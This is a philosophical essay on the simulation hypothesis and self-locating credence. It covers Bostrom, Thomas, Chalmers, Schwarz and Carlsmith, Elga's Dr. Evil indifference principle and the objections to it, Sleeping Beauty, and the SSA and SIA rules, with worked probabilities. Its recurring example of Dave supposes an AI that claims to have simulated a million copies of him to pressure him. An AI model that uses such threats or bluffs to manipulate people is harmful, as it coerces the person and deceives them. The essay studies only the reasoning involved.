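Carlsmith remains wary of this argument. It requires us to give similar credence to worlds with a similar structure, but how similar two worlds are depends on how we describe them. He compares this to an old puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. We should expect half of the cubes to have sides shorter than six inches if we treat all lengths as equally likely, but only a quarter if we treat all face areas as equally likely.

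Carlsmith also worries that the reasoning may prove too much. Imagine a world where simulations seem very unlikely ever to be run, because they need far too much computing power, everyone abhors them, and an asteroid is about to wipe out humanity. Some rich civilisation elsewhere might still be running a vast number of simulations of worlds that look just like it. Unless we consider that possibility almost infinitely unlikely to begin with, the number of simulated people in it outweighs all our scientific evidence. He likens this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising a reward so large that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money. One can avoid the result by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of people, but he suspects that this just hides the problem.

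### Do deceptive scenarios deserve low credence?

Bertha expects the soul to treat simulated and unsimulated lives even-handedly, but Schwarz argues in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* that it should not. Everything we have observed is compatible with the world turning into plum jam tomorrow, and there are at least as many possible worlds where it does as where it does not. Yet we are right to ignore this possibility, so it must have had very low credence from the start. Schwarz thinks the same of the possibility that he is Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating a café and a laptop. If a simulation would deceive us about our surroundings, it belongs with these cases. He admits that this begs the question against people who believe they are simulated, but he does not think we have to argue from premises that sceptics accept.

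Schwarz also argues that his experiences are evidence against the hypothesis, because most programs that generate experiences would produce poorer and more chaotic ones. This argument is weaker against Bostrom, who compares us only with simulated people whose experiences are like ours.

Chalmers denies that a simulation has to be deceptive. On his view, which he calls simulation realism, the tables in a simulation are real tables made of digital processes. Physics describes the world by its structure, so a photon is whatever plays the role of a photon, and in a simulation some digital process plays that role. The philosopher Terence Horgan objects that people in a simulation would be wrong about nearly everything, since the objects they seem to see are not laid out in space at all. Chalmers replies that an apple looks coated in a simple, primitive redness, and we still call apples red even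 though we discovered long ago that they have no such coating. In the same way, physics has probably shown that space as it appears to us does not exist, but the basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If Chalmers is right, Rat's simulated twin does have hands, and externalists lose their best example.

Realism is most reassuring if the simulation is large. Schwitzgebel has suggested that we might live in a simulation of a single city, where news from abroad is fake and returning travellers acquire false memories of their trips. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) doubts that this would be easy. If he remembers a long video call from New York to Schwitzgebel in California, something must have produced Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation. That would take something close to a simulation of Schwitzgebel, who would talk about other people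 in turn, and soon the simulation would have to include most of the Earth. Chalmers therefore expects simulations to be either very large or tiny, such as one person alone in a room for a few minutes. He points out, as Bostrom did with me-simulations, that the tiny ones would have to vastly outnumber the large ones to contain most simulated people. He still allows a probability of at least one in ten that our simulation is small, if we are in one.

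A copy of Dave would be in a tiny simulation. The AI could easily supply his memories by taking them from a man who lived through the events. The desk in front of the copy may be a real desk in Chalmers's sense, but the street outside and the family he hopes to see that evening do not exist in his world.

Schwarz is not convinced by simulation realism, and he thinks his argument survives even if it is true. Even if the tables are real, the simulation hypothesis adds a hidden outer layer to reality, and he sees no more reason to believe in that layer than in ectoplasmic angels who fill the café without touching ordinary matter. The comparison is not quite fair, because Bostrom's estimates give some reason to expect simulations, while nothing in physics leads us to expect such angels. Schwarz concedes that if Chalmers is right that the tables are real, someone could consistently believe in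 the outer layer on empirical grounds, but he finds such a layer implausible.

Schwarz argues against indifference using Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance from random movements of matter, complete with false memories. Some cosmological theories imply that far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary people have experiences like ours. Under indifference, each of us should then be almost certain of being a Boltzmann brain. But the science behind these theories also implies that we live on a planet orbiting a star, and Boltzmann brains do not live on planets, so nobody can be confident both of being a Boltzmann brain and of living on a planet. Schwarz concludes that we must either distrust our empirical methods or reject indifference, and he rejects indifference.

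Bostrom suggests a less drastic solution in *The Simulation Argument*, where he comments on a similar argument by the philosopher Lyle Crawford. He would keep the reasoning but reject the theories that make Boltzmann brains so common. Cosmologists now mostly use the problem this way. Applied to simulations, this means that if we are sure we are not simulated, we should also be sure that simulated people like us are rare. That leads back to one of Bostrom's first two propositions. Schwarz, by contrast, has no firm view about how many simulated people there are, and would think himself unsimulated even if they were the majority.

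### A small chance of very many simulations

Bostrom's argument leaves an easy way out for anyone who thinks that simulated people are probably rare. Thomas tries to close it by arguing that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. His argument needs only a small chance that, if we are unsimulated, there are very many simulated people. He does not have to show that they would probably outnumber everyone else in that case.

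Thomas replaces the claim that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones with a claim about the *expected* ratio between them, the average of the possible ratios weighted by their probabilities. A one in a thousand chance of a billion simulated people for each unsimulated one gives an expected ratio of a million. He counts only people who live on something like twenty-first-century Earth, and he asks what ratio we should expect assuming we are not simulated. This also reduces the problem of selective scepticism, because under that assumption we can take our evidence about computers at face value.

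In Thomas's own example, if I am unsimulated, there is a 90 percent chance that no simulated people exist and a 10 percent chance that there are 100 for each unsimulated person. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. That leaves three possibilities to compare:

- No simulated people exist, and I am unsimulated. Give this a weight of 9.
- Simulated people outnumber the others by 100 to 1, and I am unsimulated. This has a weight of 1, because the first possibility is nine times as likely.
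- Simulated people outnumber the others by 100 to 1, and I am simulated. This has a weight of 100, because in such a world the odds that I am simulated are 100 to 1.

The total weight of being simulated is 100 and that of being unsimulated is 10, so the odds that I am simulated are 10 to 1, the same as the expected ratio. Thomas proves that, in general, if I have no other relevant evidence, the odds that I am simulated are at least as high as the ratio I should expect if I am not.

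Carlsmith accepts the mathematics but not the starting point. Suppose that before I had heard of any simulation argument, I thought there was a 10 percent chance of many simulations and took it for granted that I was outside them. The argument then persuades me that if there are many, I am almost certainly in one. I have to revise my credences, and I can do so in two ways. I can do as Thomas does and keep the odds at 9 to 1 against there being many simulations, given that I am unsimulated, or I can keep my overall credence of 10 percent that there are many simulations.

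| Possibility | Keeping odds of 9 to 1 | Keeping 10% for many simulations |
|---|---|---|
| No simulations, and I am unsimulated | 8.2% | 90% |
| Many simulations, and I am unsimulated | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Many simulations, and I am simulated | 90.9% | 9.9% |

The right-hand column also has the odd implication that if we are unsimulated, the chance that there will be many simulations is only about one in nine hundred, whatever engineers say about the prospects. Carlsmith admits that this is presumptuous, but he finds it less presumptuous than being nearly certain that we are simulated, especially in a world where all the evidence suggests that simulations will never exist.

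Thomas sees a different weakness in his argument, since we may have other relevant evidence after all. We would ordinarily say we know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Most simulated worlds probably are not, because it takes less computing power to simulate a small inhabited region and make the rest look vast. If we really know that our universe is as large as it looks, we have strong evidence that we are not simulated. An internalist can reply that we only know how it looks. Thomas prefers externalism, and he tentatively suggests that the appearances make it so likely that we are simulated that we cannot claim to know the universe's true size.

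He also explains why finding simulations need not make it more likely that one is in a simulation. Suppose that people in an unsimulated world run 100 simulated worlds, and that each of those runs 100 more, which run none. Only about 1 percent of the simulated worlds then contain simulations, while the unsimulated world certainly does. Someone here who finds simulations running in her world therefore has evidence that it is unsimulated. Thomas notes that matters may be more complicated if the simulations contain exact duplicates of the person who finds them. She is then in the same position as Elga's Dr. Evil and Dave.

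### Would anyone run them?

Bostrom's and Thomas's arguments both depend on a realistic chance that someone will create many conscious people like us. In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) use two theories of consciousness to question this. According to panpsychism, consciousness or something close to it is a basic feature of matter, like mass or charge. According to panqualityism, qualities such as greenness belong to things like grass, whether or not anyone experiences them. If either theory is true, a digital simulation of a brain may have no experiences, just as a digital model of a thermometer contains no mercury. In that case, the only people in simulations would be biological brains wired to a computer.

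They first doubt that an advanced civilisation would connect many brains to simulations of lives like ours. People who play video games prefer magic and heroism to routine and illness, and a civilisation that had survived for so long would probably be too decent to enslave people in this way. They also doubt Chalmers's realism, because a brain in such a simulation might be surrounded by people without minds and grass without greenness, so many of its most important beliefs would be false. They grant that the grass would still be green in another, purely structural sense.

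Summers and Arvan do not claim that either theory is true, so their doubts can lower one's credence in being simulated but not remove it. Their evidence about motives is also rather weak, because video games show what people do for fun, which may be a poor guide to what historians or physicists would do with a planet-sized computer.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, goes further and does not take the simulation hypothesis seriously. He reports that Chalmers gives it a probability of about 25 percent. Godfrey-Smith points out that the argument is supposed to work from our own picture of the world, including what intelligent agents want. Whenever its defenders say "who knows why they'd do it?", they give up some of what sets it apart from ordinary scepticism. He sees no good reason for researchers to simulate a whole world instead of a small part of one, and he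 thinks that anyone who did it for entertainment would have to be rather sadistic. He also thinks the premise of *The Matrix*, that machines use humans as a source of electricity, makes no sense, because the machines would have to feed them. Finally, he doubts that software could be conscious, and he thinks that if it can't be, simulated minds would take too many resources to create in large numbers.

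Chalmers replies that people already run simulations for science, engineering and prediction, and that an advanced civilisation might simulate whole universes with different laws to learn what kinds of universe are possible. Cost, ethics or lack of interest might stop them, but Bostrom's second proposition already allows for that. Chalmers then asks how low Godfrey-Smith's credence in the simulation hypothesis can reasonably be. Suppose Godfrey-Smith gives only 10 percent to the claim that conscious, humanlike simulated people are possible, and 10 percent to the claim that unsimulated people will create many of them. If these are independent and there are no other obstacles, there is a 1 percent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. Chalmers considers that enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

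If each claim is given a probability of 1 percent, however, the result is one in ten thousand, so the answer depends heavily on the figures chosen. Godfrey-Smith calls his own view of consciousness a bet and allows that it may be misguided, so he cannot easily put the first figure much below 10 percent. To reach a negligible probability, he would have to be nearly certain that nobody will ever want to run such simulations in large numbers.

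## If you know that a copy of you exists, how sure can you be that you are the original?

Dave can suspect that the AI is lying about the copies, but Dr. Evil knows that the Philosophy Defense Force has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. The Force's letter begins "Dear Sir" and apologises for not using his name.

Elga argues that the letter should make Dr. Evil think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and that it would be a mistake to decide in advance to ignore any such letter. Dr. Evil might defend that policy by saying that he is sure who he is and doesn't care what happens to duplicates. He might add that if the Force makes a duplicate, the duplicate should be equally sure that he is Dr. Evil, and is just unlucky to be wrong.

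### Elga's principle

Elga derives this verdict from a general principle: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Two centered worlds (possible worlds with a marked person and time) are similar if they meet both of these conditions:

- They contain the same possible world, so they differ at most in who the marked person is and what time it is.
- The marked people, at the marked times, are in states that they cannot tell apart from within. They have the same apparent memories, and their experiences feel just the same.

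Dr. Evil and his duplicate meet both conditions, so each should think it 50 percent likely that he is Dr. Evil.

Without the first condition, the principle would require everyone to doubt that they have a body. We can imagine a world in which a lone brain in a vat has exactly the reader's present experiences. If all positions that feel the same deserved equal credence, the reader would have to consider being that brain just as likely as being a person with a book or a screen. Elga rejects this stronger rule as absurd. The brain belongs to a different possible world, which we may consider far-fetched from the start, and his principle does not cover comparisons between worlds.

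The philosopher Hartry Field imagined a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that they are all receiving their experiences from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of these brains are in the same state as he is, he should wonder whether he is one of them, and if there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is. He already believes that the brains exist, so to suppose that he is one of them, he only has to change his mind about his own place in the world.

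Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, noticed that someone can obey Elga's principle, as worded, and still be certain that he is the original. A centered world settles every detail, including details about which the person has no idea. Suppose Dr. Evil hears of a new element whose half-life is between one and two nanoseconds, and finds every value in that range equally plausible. There are infinitely many values, so he gives zero credence to each one, and therefore to every centered world. He now obeys the principle even if he is certain that he is on the moon, because all his centered worlds have the same credence, zero. Weatherson fixes this by applying the principle directly to broader descriptions, such as "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am the duplicate", and he thinks that Elga should accept the change.

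### Why not trust your memories?

Elga argues that Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as Dr. Evil don't settle whether he is Dr. Evil. He compares the case to that of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car for the night. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first time. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier awakening. If he concludes from this that it is one o'clock, he will be right, but the same reasoning would mislead him at two.

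Elga agrees that people should trust their memories unless their other beliefs undermine those memories. Someone who doesn't remember being tickled in the last five minutes can normally be sure that nobody has tickled them. But if they were convinced that they immediately forget every tickle, the lack of a memory would not be evidence either way. O'Leary also has reason to distrust his memories, because he is confident that his present state, memories included, occurs twice and is misleading on one of those occasions. Dr. Evil has the same reason to distrust his memories of being Dr. Evil.

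This shows at most that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is. He might still think one possibility much more likely than the other, so Elga needs a further argument that he should treat them as equally likely.

### The proof

Elga's argument concerns a man named Al, who knows in advance what the researchers are going to do. It uses three cases:

- Duplication: while Al sleeps, researchers create a duplicate of him in a duplicate environment. The next morning, both wake up in states that they cannot tell apart from within.
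- Toss and Duplication: the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. They duplicate Al however it lands, and both wake up.
- Coma: the researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al, but let only one of the two wake up. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate stays in a coma. If it lands tails, the duplicate wakes and Al stays in a coma.

In Toss and Duplication, the coin makes no difference to the copying, so Al should be exactly as confident of being Al as he would be in Duplication. The coin simply gives Elga a known probability to work with. When Al wakes up, he has four possibilities to consider. The coin landed heads and he is Al (HA), or it landed heads and he is the duplicate (HD), and there are two similar possibilities for tails (TA and TD). Elga makes three claims about his credence in heads, H:

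Chance claim: Cr(H) = 0.1. Al knew the chance of heads before he fell asleep, and he has learned nothing about the toss since.

The irrelevance claim is that Cr(H | HA or TA) = 0.1, meaning that someone who learns "HA or TA" should have a credence of 0.1 that the coin landed heads. Learning "HA or TA" tells him only that he is Al, which is no evidence about how the coin landed.

According to the coma claim, Al should still give heads a probability of 10 percent if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. In symbols, Cr(H | HA or TD) = 0.1.

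Elga recognises that the Coma claim is controversial. He defends it by pointing out that anyone who wakes up in Coma knows exactly "HA or TD", so the question is how confident that person should be of heads. Al gave heads 10 percent the night before, and Elga thinks that he wakes up with no new information about the toss. Elga adds that Al had trouble getting to sleep, because he knew that tails would put him in a coma. If the person who wakes up trusted his memories of being Al, he would announce with relief that he had escaped the coma. Al could then have predicted the night before that whoever woke would be confident of heads, even though heads had only a 10 percent chance, which Elga finds plainly wrong.

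The rest is algebra. A conditional credence is the credence in both things together divided by the credence in the condition, so the Irrelevance and Coma claims become:

Cr(HA) / (Cr(HA) + Cr(TA)) = 0.1

Cr(HA) / (Cr(HA) + Cr(TD)) = 0.1

The two fractions have the same numerator and the same value, so their denominators are equal, and Cr(TA) = Cr(TD). By the Chance claim, the two tails possibilities add up to 0.9, so each gets 0.45. Substituting 0.45 for Cr(TA) in the first equation gives Cr(HA) = 0.05. The two heads possibilities add up to 0.1, which leaves 0.05 for HD. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

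Elga extends the argument to people who are also unsure about other things by comparing two similar centered worlds at a time. Given that he is either the original or copy 1, someone with a million copies should have a credence of one half that he is the original. The same holds for copy 2 and every other copy. He can meet all these conditions only by giving equal credence to being each of the 1,000,001 people.

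### Is the proof circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept all of this except the claim that in Coma, Al wakes up with no new information about the toss. They point out that he went to sleep sure that he was Al and wakes up unsure. He also knows that the coin landed heads if he is Al and tails if he is the duplicate, so any opinion he has about who he is affects how confident he should be of heads.

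Suppose Al would be 90 percent sure of being Al when he wakes in Toss and Duplication. The table compares him with someone who follows Elga's principle. The last row shows what each should think if he wakes in Coma, where he can rule out HD and TA.

| | 50% sure of being Al | 90% sure of being Al |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and I am Al (HA) | 5% | 9% |
| Heads, and I am the duplicate (HD) | 5% | 1% |
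| Tails, and I am Al (TA) | 45% | 81% |
| Tails, and I am the duplicate (TD) | 45% | 9% |
| Credence in heads on waking in Coma | 5 / (5 + 45) = 10% | 9 / (9 + 9) = 50% |

The more confident Al should raise his credence in heads from 10 percent to 50 percent. Azhar and colleagues express this with a correction factor, F, by which he must multiply the 10 percent. If a is his credence in being Al when he wakes up in Toss and Duplication, then

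F = a / (0.1 × a + 0.9 × (1 − a))

For a = 0.9, the factor is 0.9 / 0.18 = 5. It equals 1, leaving the 10 percent unchanged, only if a is one half. So the reasoning behind the Coma claim already assumes the even split that Elga set out to prove. When Azhar and colleagues redo his algebra with the factor included, they get back whatever value of a they started with. Al can choose any value without contradicting himself, so the proof does not show that he must choose one half.

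The answer of 50 percent is coherent but unattractive. If researchers ran Coma a thousand times, the coin would land heads about a hundred times, yet every person who woke up would give heads 50 percent. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to believe the Coma claim that doesn't depend on the even split. Elga's reply, which Azhar and colleagues report from an exchange of emails, allows for such a reason. He said that treating the Coma claim as an undefended premise avoids the circularity, as long as the claim has some appeal to people not already committed to his principle. It has that appeal for Elga but not for Azhar and colleagues, and both sides agree that intelligent people may differ over it. Azhar and colleagues still consider the principle reasonable. They see an even split as a sensible default if Al has no reason to think he is more likely to be one of the two than the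 other.

One can also accept that a person who wakes up in Coma should give heads 10 percent and still reject the proof. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that Coma is only superficially about self-location. Only one person wakes up, so "Who am I?" amounts to "How did the coin land?", and the coin has a known chance. In Toss and Duplication, both people are awake in the same world, and no fact about the coin settles which of them you are. Coma may therefore have a clearly right credence even if Toss and Duplication has none, in which case Elga cannot carry the 10 percent from one case to the other.

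Elga anticipated doubts about this step and described an intermediate case, in which both people wake up and the researchers put one of them into a coma five minutes later. Anyone still awake after that has learned "HA or TD". Elga then shortened the delay until it disappeared, which turned the case into Coma. This argument is persuasive if there is a right credence for Al to hold during the five minutes, but a critic who doubts this can also doubt that there is a right way to update the credence. *Against Self-Location* suggests that the principle may describe how people like us naturally assign credences. It warns against drawing serious scientific conclusions from the principle, but doesn't tell us to give it up.

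### The Monty Hall objection

In the Monty Hall problem, a player on a game show chooses one of three doors, hoping to find a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door that doesn't hide it, then lets the player switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, though many players think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. Suppose the player chooses door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and would have opened door 3 only half the time (assuming that he chooses at random). Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* draws the general lesson that we should consider how we came to learn something, and what else we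 might have learned.

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga makes the same kind of mistake in reasoning as the players who stay with their first door. Using the numbers in the table, a person who is 90 percent sure of being Al should give himself a 90 percent chance of waking up if the coin lands heads, but only a 10 percent chance if it lands tails. Waking up is therefore nine times as likely on heads as on tails. This cancels the initial odds of nine to one against heads, so when he wakes up he should think heads is 50 percent likely. If he kept to 10 percent, he would be ignoring how his evidence reached him, as the players do.

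Read this way, the objection has the same force as the charge of circularity. If someone thinks he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, waking up is equally likely for him on heads and tails, so 10 percent is correct. Marcoci's objection removes a reason for the even split but gives no reason for a different split.

Other philosophers have tried to reach the even split without Elga's coin. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, derive it from a principle they call Strong ESP. They hold, for example, that Dr. Evil should be no less doubtful about being on the moon if the replica exists at a different time. But Marcoci (2017), in *Formal explorations in collective and individual rationality*, claims that all existing justifications of the principle make the Monty Hall mistake.

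### Ignorance and known risk

Weatherson objects to the principle itself as well as to the proof. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty, as the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes did in the 1920s and 1930s. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Keynes's examples of uncertainty include the price of copper twenty years ahead. He thought there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability in such cases. Weatherson thinks that uncertainty is our normal condition, and that we need a good reason before we use an exact probability. Elga's principle derives one just from Al's inability to tell who he is. Weatherson compares this to the computing maxim "garbage in, garbage out", because the principle is supposed to turn ignorance into a guide to life.

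He would represent Al's state of mind by a range of credences. Al's credence that he is Al might range from 20 to 80 percent, and his credence that he is the duplicate would have the same range. This treats the two possibilities alike, which is what makes Elga's principle attractive, but it does not commit Al to 50 percent.

On this view the Coma claim fails too, because uncertainty about one thing can spread to another. In Weatherson's example, Mack bets on a six-horse race by rolling a fair die and backing the horse with that number. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. At first her credence that Mack rolled a two is one-sixth. Then she learns from the sound of a party next door that Mack has won. Now she knows that he rolled a two if and only if horse 2 won, so her credence that he rolled a two should be as vague as her credence that horse 2 won. Coma links the coin toss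 to Al's identity in the same way. If Al's credence that he is Al ranges from 20 to 80 percent, applying the correction factor gives a range for heads of about 3 to 31 percent.

One of Weatherson's other arguments is weaker. He suggests that Al's stray thoughts on waking might be evidence about who he is. But in Elga's cases the duplicate has the same thoughts, so Al can't use them to tell which of the two he is.

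It is hard to say whether Al's situation is more like roulette or the price of copper. No random process has assigned him to one of two bodies, as the wheel assigns the ball to a slot. But Al also has nothing to weigh, whereas copper is hard to predict because many things push its price in different directions and we can't weigh them all. A very wide range is also hard to accept, because if Al's credence in being the original runs from 0 to 100 percent, no imperfect evidence can narrow it. A wristband marked "original" that is right 99 times out of 100 would leave him exactly as unsure as before.

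### Infinitely many copies

In another of Weatherson's stories, Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan. Each woman has a serial number written on her in invisible ink, starting with 0 for the original. By Elga's principle, Morgan should give every number the same credence. That credence must be zero, because any positive credence, added up over enough numbers, would exceed 1. Morgan is certain that she has some number, yet her credences in the individual numbers sum to 0 rather than 1. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities.

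Dr. Evil has also made all the Morgans immortal. Every fifty years he wipes their memories and records on each one's right leg how many times he has done so. Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as large as her right number. If she learned that the left number was 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers would make the answer yes, so she would be certain that it was no. If she learned instead that the right number was 68, only 68 possible left numbers would make the answer no, so she would be certain that it was yes. Whatever the numbers are, she knows in advance that looking at only her left leg would convince her that the answer is no, and looking at only her right leg would convince her that it is yes.

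Weatherson takes this as good evidence against the principle, though he concedes it is not conclusive. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity for an independent reason. He thought a person could reasonably regard all whole numbers as equally likely, which the rule does not allow.

The problem can arise without an actual infinity of copies. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on six. Otherwise he will provisionally release him, make two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and roll once for both. If they escape too, he will make two duplicates of each of them, and so on. Odysseus, who may be one of the duplicates, first reasons that he has a one in six chance of being tortured on the next roll. But if the process ends after one round, one person out of one is tortured. If it ends after two rounds, two out of three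 are, and after three rounds, four out of seven. More than half are tortured whenever the process ends, so he should apparently think his chance of torture is more than one half.

Weatherson attributes the conflict to a faulty last step. If infinitely many people are possible, someone who accepts Elga's principle cannot assume that something more than half likely given each possible total number of people is also more than half likely overall. The chance that the die never lands on six is zero, but the inference fails because this outcome is still possible.

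### A million copies

In Alexander's version of the threat, the listener hears of exactly a million copies. If he knows this is true, Morgan's problem does not arise, because he can give an equal credence above zero to being each of the 1,000,001 people, and the credences add up to 1. Limiting the principle to a fixed, finite number of copies makes it less general, but it still covers this listener's case.

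The charge of circularity, the Monty Hall objection and the argument of *Against Self-Location* all allow him to be 90 percent sure that he is the original without contradicting himself. He must then think he is nine million times as likely to be the original as to be any given copy. If the copies reason as he does, a million people will be 90 percent sure of something false. He would need a strong reason to think he is the exception, and these objections do not give him one. If he follows the default that Azhar and colleagues recommend, his probability of being the original is again about one in a million. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), which applies Elga's principle to a different puzzle, calls it somewhat unsettling that the principle favours situations in which we have many duplicates.

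A person's memories might be some evidence that he is the original. Elga mentions a view, which he credits to the philosopher Jim Pryor, that news of the copying only partly undermines this evidence. Suppose his memories still make him ten times as likely to be the original as to be any given copy. He could then be 91 percent sure of being the original if there were one copy, but only 0.001 percent sure if there were a million. To stay confident, he would have to hold that the news barely weakens the evidence from his memories, or that he has evidence that every copy lacks. Some externalists about evidence might say this, but most accept that such news can defeat the evidence of sight, and the same should go for memory.

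Weatherson's distinction between risk and uncertainty would help the listener more, because he could refuse to accept the figure of 99.9999 percent. How much it helps depends on how wide a range of credences he has. If his credence in being any one of these people ranges from 0.5 to 2 in a million, he must still be almost certain that he is a copy. If it ranges from 0 to 100 percent, he no longer has to think that he is probably a copy. But he must treat the copies as he treats the original, so he can't conclude that he is probably the original either.

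## What if you do not know whether the copies exist?

Someone who knows that the copies are running can use Elga's principle to divide his confidence between being the original and being one of the copies, but Dave has only the AI's word that they exist. In one possible world, the AI has run a million copies, and 1,000,001 people read its message. In another, it is bluffing, and only Dave reads the message. The principle does not determine how likely each world is.

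Suppose Dave knows a good deal about AI systems and their hardware. On that evidence, he gives a credence of only p = 0.001 to the claim that the AI really ran the N = 1,000,000 copies. The AI would send the same message if it were bluffing, so the wording doesn't help him decide. But if the AI is honest, a million more people are reading the message, and philosophers disagree about whether this should make Dave more inclined to believe the AI.

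### Sleeping Beauty

A puzzle called Sleeping Beauty raises the same issue on a smaller scale. On Sunday night, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

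"Halfers" answer one half, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake up at least once. "Thirders" answer one third. Elga is a thirder, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* defends his argument. If someone told Beauty that it was Monday, she should give heads one half, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin after Monday's awakening. So she should consider heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday equally likely. Elga's indifference principle implies that she should also consider tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday equally likely. That makes three equally likely possibilities, and the coin landed heads in one of them.

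For Dave, heads corresponds to the bluff and tails to the copies. *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) finds that both answers are compatible with probability theory, so choosing between them requires some other basis. According to *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), philosophers still disagree partly because every known approach leads to paradoxical conclusions.

### Two rules and three answers

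Most of the debate concerns two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you favour possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. If we count each of Beauty's awakenings as a separate observer, SSA leads to the halfer answer and SIA to the thirder answer.

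Carlsmith writes both rules as ways to adjust your starting credence in each possible world. Let n be the number of observers in a world who have exactly your evidence, and let r be the number of observers in the reference class. Under SIA, you multiply the starting credence by n, and under SSA by n/r. You then rescale the results to add up to 1, and divide each world's share equally among that world's n observers.

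Dave starts with 0.999 for the bluff, where n is 1, and 0.001 for the copies, where n is 1,000,001. Under SIA, these become weights of 0.999 and 1,000.001. Of the second weight, 1,000 belongs to the copies and 0.001 to the original, and the total is 1,001. In symbols:

Cr(copy) = pN / (pN + 1) = 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 0.999

The answer under SSA depends on the reference class. If it includes only people in exactly Dave's situation, then n and r are equal in both worlds, so neither starting credence changes. Dave still gives 0.001 to the existence of the copies, and then has to allow for the chance that he is the original even if they exist:

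Cr(copy) = p × N / (N + 1) = 0.001 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,001 ≈ 0.001

Now suppose that the reference class also includes the eight billion other people on Earth. If the AI is bluffing, one person in 8,000,000,001 reads the message. If it is honest, 1,000,001 people out of 8,001,000,001 read it, or about one in 8,001. The weights are therefore:

Bluff: 0.999 × 1 / 8,000,000,001 ≈ 0.000000000125

Copies: 0.001 × 1,000,001 / 8,001,000,001 ≈ 0.000000125

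The second weight is about a thousand times the first, so Dave's credence that he is a copy is again about 0.999. It differs from the SIA figure only in the seventh decimal place.

Everyone in the narrow reference class reads the message whether or not the copies exist, so Dave should expect to read it. If the class also includes the other eight billion people, reading the message is rare, and the copies make it almost a million times more common. A million copies hardly enlarge a class of eight billion, so the *share* of readers grows almost in proportion to their *number*, which is what SIA counts. Carlsmith describes the same effect with a large population of chimpanzees in place of the other people.

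Classes of intermediate size give intermediate answers:

| Rule | Who counts | Dave's credence that he is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Only people in exactly his situation | 0.001 |
| SSA | Those people and 999 colleagues | 0.5 |
| SSA | Those people and eight billion others | 0.999 |
| SIA | Only people in exactly his situation | 0.999 |

### The trouble with reference classes

It is hard to see why Dave's colleagues should matter so much, since they are not reading the message and he knows that he is not one of them. The narrow class avoids this problem, but Carlsmith shows that it gives the wrong answer in a simple case. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people. If it lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket and the others get blue ones, and if it lands tails, all ten get red jackets. Someone who finds that her jacket is red has good evidence for tails, because she was ten times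 as likely to see red in that case. SIA gives her a credence of 1/11 in heads. But if her reference class contains only people in red jackets, SSA leaves her credence in heads at 1/2.

A defender of SSA therefore needs a wider reference class, and has to decide whether it includes chimpanzees, simulated minds or aliens. Bostrom, who defends SSA, compares this choice to the credences people have before they look at the evidence. Reasonable people may differ about those too, but strong evidence tends to bring them closer together. Carlsmith grants that the comparison helps, but still counts it against a theory if it needs another subjective ingredient that nobody can explain. The comparison doesn't help Dave much, because his answer ranges from 0.001 to 0.999 and he can't expect further evidence if the simulation is good enough.

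SSA also has strange implications. A halfer who follows it and wakes up as Beauty assigns one half to heads-and-Monday and a quarter to each of the two tails awakenings. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to two thirds, even if the researchers have yet to toss the coin. Carlsmith describes a more extreme case. You wake up in a red jacket, and God tells you that you are the only person so far. He will now toss a fair coin and create a million people in blue jackets if it lands tails, but nobody if it lands heads. If those people would belong to your reference class, SSA implies that you should be about a million times as confident of heads as of tails, because only about one person in a million would have a red jacket if the coin landed tails.

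In another of his cases, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you have a button that would create a trillion people in blue jackets. You firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. SSA then leads you to expect the boulder to swerve.

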